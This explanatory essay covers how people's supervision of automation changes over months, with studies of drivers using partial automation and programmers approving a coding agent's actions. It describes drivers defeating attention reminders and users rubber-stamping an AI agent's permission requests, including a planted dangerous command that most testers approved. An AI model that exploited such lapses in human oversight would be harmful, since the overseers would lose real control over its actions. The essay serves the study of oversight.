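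Managers can easily misjudge whether their staff still have a skill, as the accounting case suggests. They can find out by asking staff to do the work without the software for a day, while the software is still available if needed.

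## How the working relationship changes over months and years

Skills fade over months or years, but most experiments on trust and monitoring last no more than a few hours. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people supervised engine gauges for a total of two hours. Even the operators who ran a pasteurisation plant for sixty trials finished within three days.

A short experiment measures trust while it is still changing quickly. In Guo and Yang's model, a failure on the first day lowers trust much more than the same failure a year later. Habits also take time to form. A driver with a new car may decide on each trip whether to let it steer, and half a year later turn on automated steering at every motorway entrance without thinking about it.

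The machine and the job change too. A software update can alter how a car steers, so the owner's past experience is partly with a car that behaved differently. Organisations also rearrange work around automation they have come to rely on. Anthropic, which makes the AI agents used at the self-driving vehicle developer Nuro, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the agents work on research overnight and leave finished code for people to review in the morning. The engineers now check the result instead of each step, a change that an experiment with one person at one screen would miss.

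### What a lasting partnership might need

Some researchers compare long-term work with a machine to work with a colleague. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, begin with what people need in order to work together:

- They agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to tell each other if they have to drop out. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact.
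- Each can predict what the others will do.
- Each can redirect the others when priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

Common ground takes continual work to maintain. During an army exercise that researchers watched, an important event appeared on the whole staff's shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one officer had noticed it, so he called the officer to check.

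Predictability usually comes from long experience together. Klein and colleagues observe that organisations with high staff turnover use written procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. Software that changes every few weeks may create a similar problem, because its users have to keep relearning how it behaves. A machine that adapts to its operator can also be harder to predict, which may discourage the operator from adapting to it.

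Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that people need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily.

A later theory tries to explain how such a partnership develops over months and years. de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that partners build up "relationship equity", a running balance of good and bad experiences with each other. They took the idea partly from research on couples. The balance should affect the partnership in two ways:

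- When it is low, the partners rely on explicit rules, such as one that a robot must ask before starting each task. As it rises, they relax the rules and work more informally.
- A high balance can absorb a mistake, while a low one makes even a small mistake damaging.

In this theory, the robot also helps to keep trust at the right level. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to enter a dark aisle where its camera works badly. If it warns its human partner and then drops a box, the partner is at least prepared. If it warns them and then makes no mistakes, it may have lowered their trust for no reason. If it drops the box without having warned them, it has to repair their trust afterwards, for example with an apology or an explanation.

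De Visser and colleagues present these ideas as propositions to test, and they leave open how to measure trust. If goodwill does absorb mistakes, it can also be dangerous. When an update makes a car's steering worse, a driver who has had two good years with the car may excuse the first errors just when they should be most alert.

### Can a machine be a teammate?

A common objection to treating machines as teammates is that, unlike human colleagues, they can't care whether the project succeeds, notice that someone looks lost or put their own plans aside to help. Klein and colleagues largely accept this. In 2004, they thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and that future machines might at best be teammates in the way that a young child or a novice can be. They also cite Billings and Woods, who argue that people and machines will always differ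 in their ability to coordinate, so such teams will always be difficult to design.

The gap has narrowed somewhat since 2004. AI agents can now discuss a plan and ask what an unclear request means, which few machines could do then. But an agent faces no consequences for deleting the wrong files, and the person who delegated the task is still accountable for the result.

The objection counts most against the Basic Compact, which requires commitment. It matters much less for predictability and the ability to redirect a machine, because neither requires the machine to have goals of its own, and researchers can test for both. Designers can therefore use most of the list without calling the machine a teammate. The term "teammate" may even mislead users if it makes them expect a clear signal when the machine can no longer do its part, since the GPS unit on the Royal Majesty gave only a one-second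 chirp.

### Four weeks in a partly automated car

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have observed how drivers change over a month. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with two systems. Adaptive cruise control managed speed and the distance to the car in front, and Pilot Assist also kept the car in its lane.

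The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. By the end, driving with no hands on the wheel was over 12 times as likely with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, Reagan said in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. With cruise control alone, drivers were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed data from these ten drivers and added 19 more. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the research, although the researchers had not asked them to. After the first update, the automatic steering cut out less often. The second made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers therefore divided the drivers into three groups and used video to measure how much of the time they spent on other activities that needed their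 eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming:

| Group | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time on other activities with Pilot Assist | Time on other activities in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drivers before the updates | 1.6 and 1.0 | 5.7%, rising to 18.8% | 12.1%, rising to 16.8% |
| Ten drivers between the updates | 2.4 and 0.6 | 7.4%, rising to 24.7% | 12.8%, falling to 9.6% |
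| Nine drivers after both updates | 18.0 and 7.9 | 31.8%, rising to 33.7% | 15.2%, rising to 18.7% |

In the first two weeks of the trial, the first two groups seemed to drive more attentively with Pilot Assist than without it. In the next two weeks, the pattern reversed. This reversal is the clearest sign in these studies that a short experiment can give the wrong answer.

However, the hours in the table are totals for each group, not for each driver, so the percentages for the first two groups are based on very little driving. The 24.7% in the second group amounts to about nine minutes. In the first group, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their Pilot Assist time in the last two weeks, or about four minutes in total for all ten drivers. The rise in hands-off driving was statistically significant in that group, but the rise in other activities was not.

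The third group had far more data and showed a different pattern. Its drivers were doing other things for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. The updates may have made them relax sooner, but the study cannot separate that explanation from the group's other differences. These drivers spent more than twice as many hours on the road as either of the other groups, and the researchers had recruited them under different rules and given them training that emphasised the benefits of the automation.

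Familiarity does not always make supervision feel easier. Reagan and colleagues describe a study in which people drove the same routes before and after six weeks with a partly automated car. Afterwards, their workload was higher when they used the automation than when they drove manually.

### Learning how long the car will wait

Drivers also learn how their car's attention reminders work. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people for a month as they drove a Tesla Model 3. None of them had used partial automation before. Tesla's system, Autopilot, checked for hands on the wheel by sensing whether the driver turned it slightly. If it sensed nothing, it responded in stages:

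1. A message asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashed on the screen.
2. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added a tone and then further tones.
3. Finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

Over the month, drivers set off more reminders but let fewer of them escalate:

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
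|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The roughly 26% increase in first-stage reminders probably understates how much the drivers changed. In the first week, they already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders but had not turned it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. Applying these shares to the rates in the table shows that reminders that began with both hands off the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles.

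Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended in the fourth week than in the first. Around the time of the reminders, they looked away from the road more and spent more time on activities unrelated to driving. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. Some had also learned how little input the sensor required, and ended a reminder by nudging the steering wheel with a knee or flicking a scroll wheel on it.

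The reminders did prevent the longest lapses. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction, but they did not test this. Their study was also limited because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips. In addition, the drivers were getting used to both a new car and Autopilot.

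Another approach is to let the driver steer a little without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that people whose cars allowed this were 40% to 48% less likely than other drivers to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. But these are drivers' predictions of their own behaviour, and the people who chose these cars may already have been more cautious.

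### Programmers and a coding agent

The largest records of how people's supervision changes with experience come from software. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, its default was a form of management by consent, in which it asked permission before each action. Users could instead choose to approve everything automatically.

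Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

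In de Visser and colleagues' terms, users relaxed a formal rule as they gained good experience. But they may also have got tired of the prompts or taken a while to find the setting. The comparison also mixes changes in individual users' behaviour with differences between users. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

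Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt to stop it. This must explain part of the rise, but a rough calculation suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Suppose each user's chance of interrupting depends only on whether automatic approval is on. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it on and only 1% with it off. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

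Improvements in the agent also make the comparison harder to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff could have intervened less because they were supervising less closely or because there was less to correct.

### Selective supervision or approval fatigue?

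These figures could mean that experienced users have learned which actions need their attention, or that they have stopped reading what they approve, a problem often called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's August announcement supports both. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, appears less often and gives the user a chance to change the agent's direction. But users may also reject more plans because more plans are wrong, so the difference does not prove that they read plans more carefully.

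A 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness either. Suppose two users each see 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and both approve 970:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reader | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 |
| Inattentive reader | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 |

To tell these users apart, a researcher needs to know which requests were dangerous. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission request partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the request. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

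Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but it cannot be the main reason for the low overall figure, since about five out of six testers missed the command even early on. Many people may never have read the requests closely. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may also have included more people who click quickly, which would exaggerate the decline. The study covered only single sessions, so it did not measure the effects of months of experience.

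Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was announcing an automatic check that replaces most permission requests. It says the check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The evidence for selective supervision is weaker, because nobody has measured whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic classified the reasons for interruptions and found that users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users can see these problems develop, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone can react.

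The most plausible interpretation is that many users have stopped reading routine requests but still supervise the plan and the result. This works well for mistakes they can find and undo later, and code is unusually easy to test. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If users no longer read most requests, requests for permission to take these irreversible actions most need to look different from the rest.

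Better data could separate the two readings:

- **Planted mistakes.** Researchers could show the same users harmless imitations of dangerous commands after 10, 100 and 500 sessions. Selective supervisors would keep catching them while approving more of everything else.
- **Reading time.** Selective supervisors should take longer over risky requests than over routine ones. People who have stopped reading would approve both equally fast.
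- **Timing of interruptions.** Records could show whether users stopped the agent before it did damage or only afterwards.
- **Results.** If experienced users supervise well, they should let through no more serious errors than newer users do on tasks of similar difficulty.

Such studies would need to follow the same people, so that dissatisfied users leaving is not mistaken for users changing their habits. They would also need to record every change to the software. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans, so many people who start using Claude Code now may never form the habit of approving each action.
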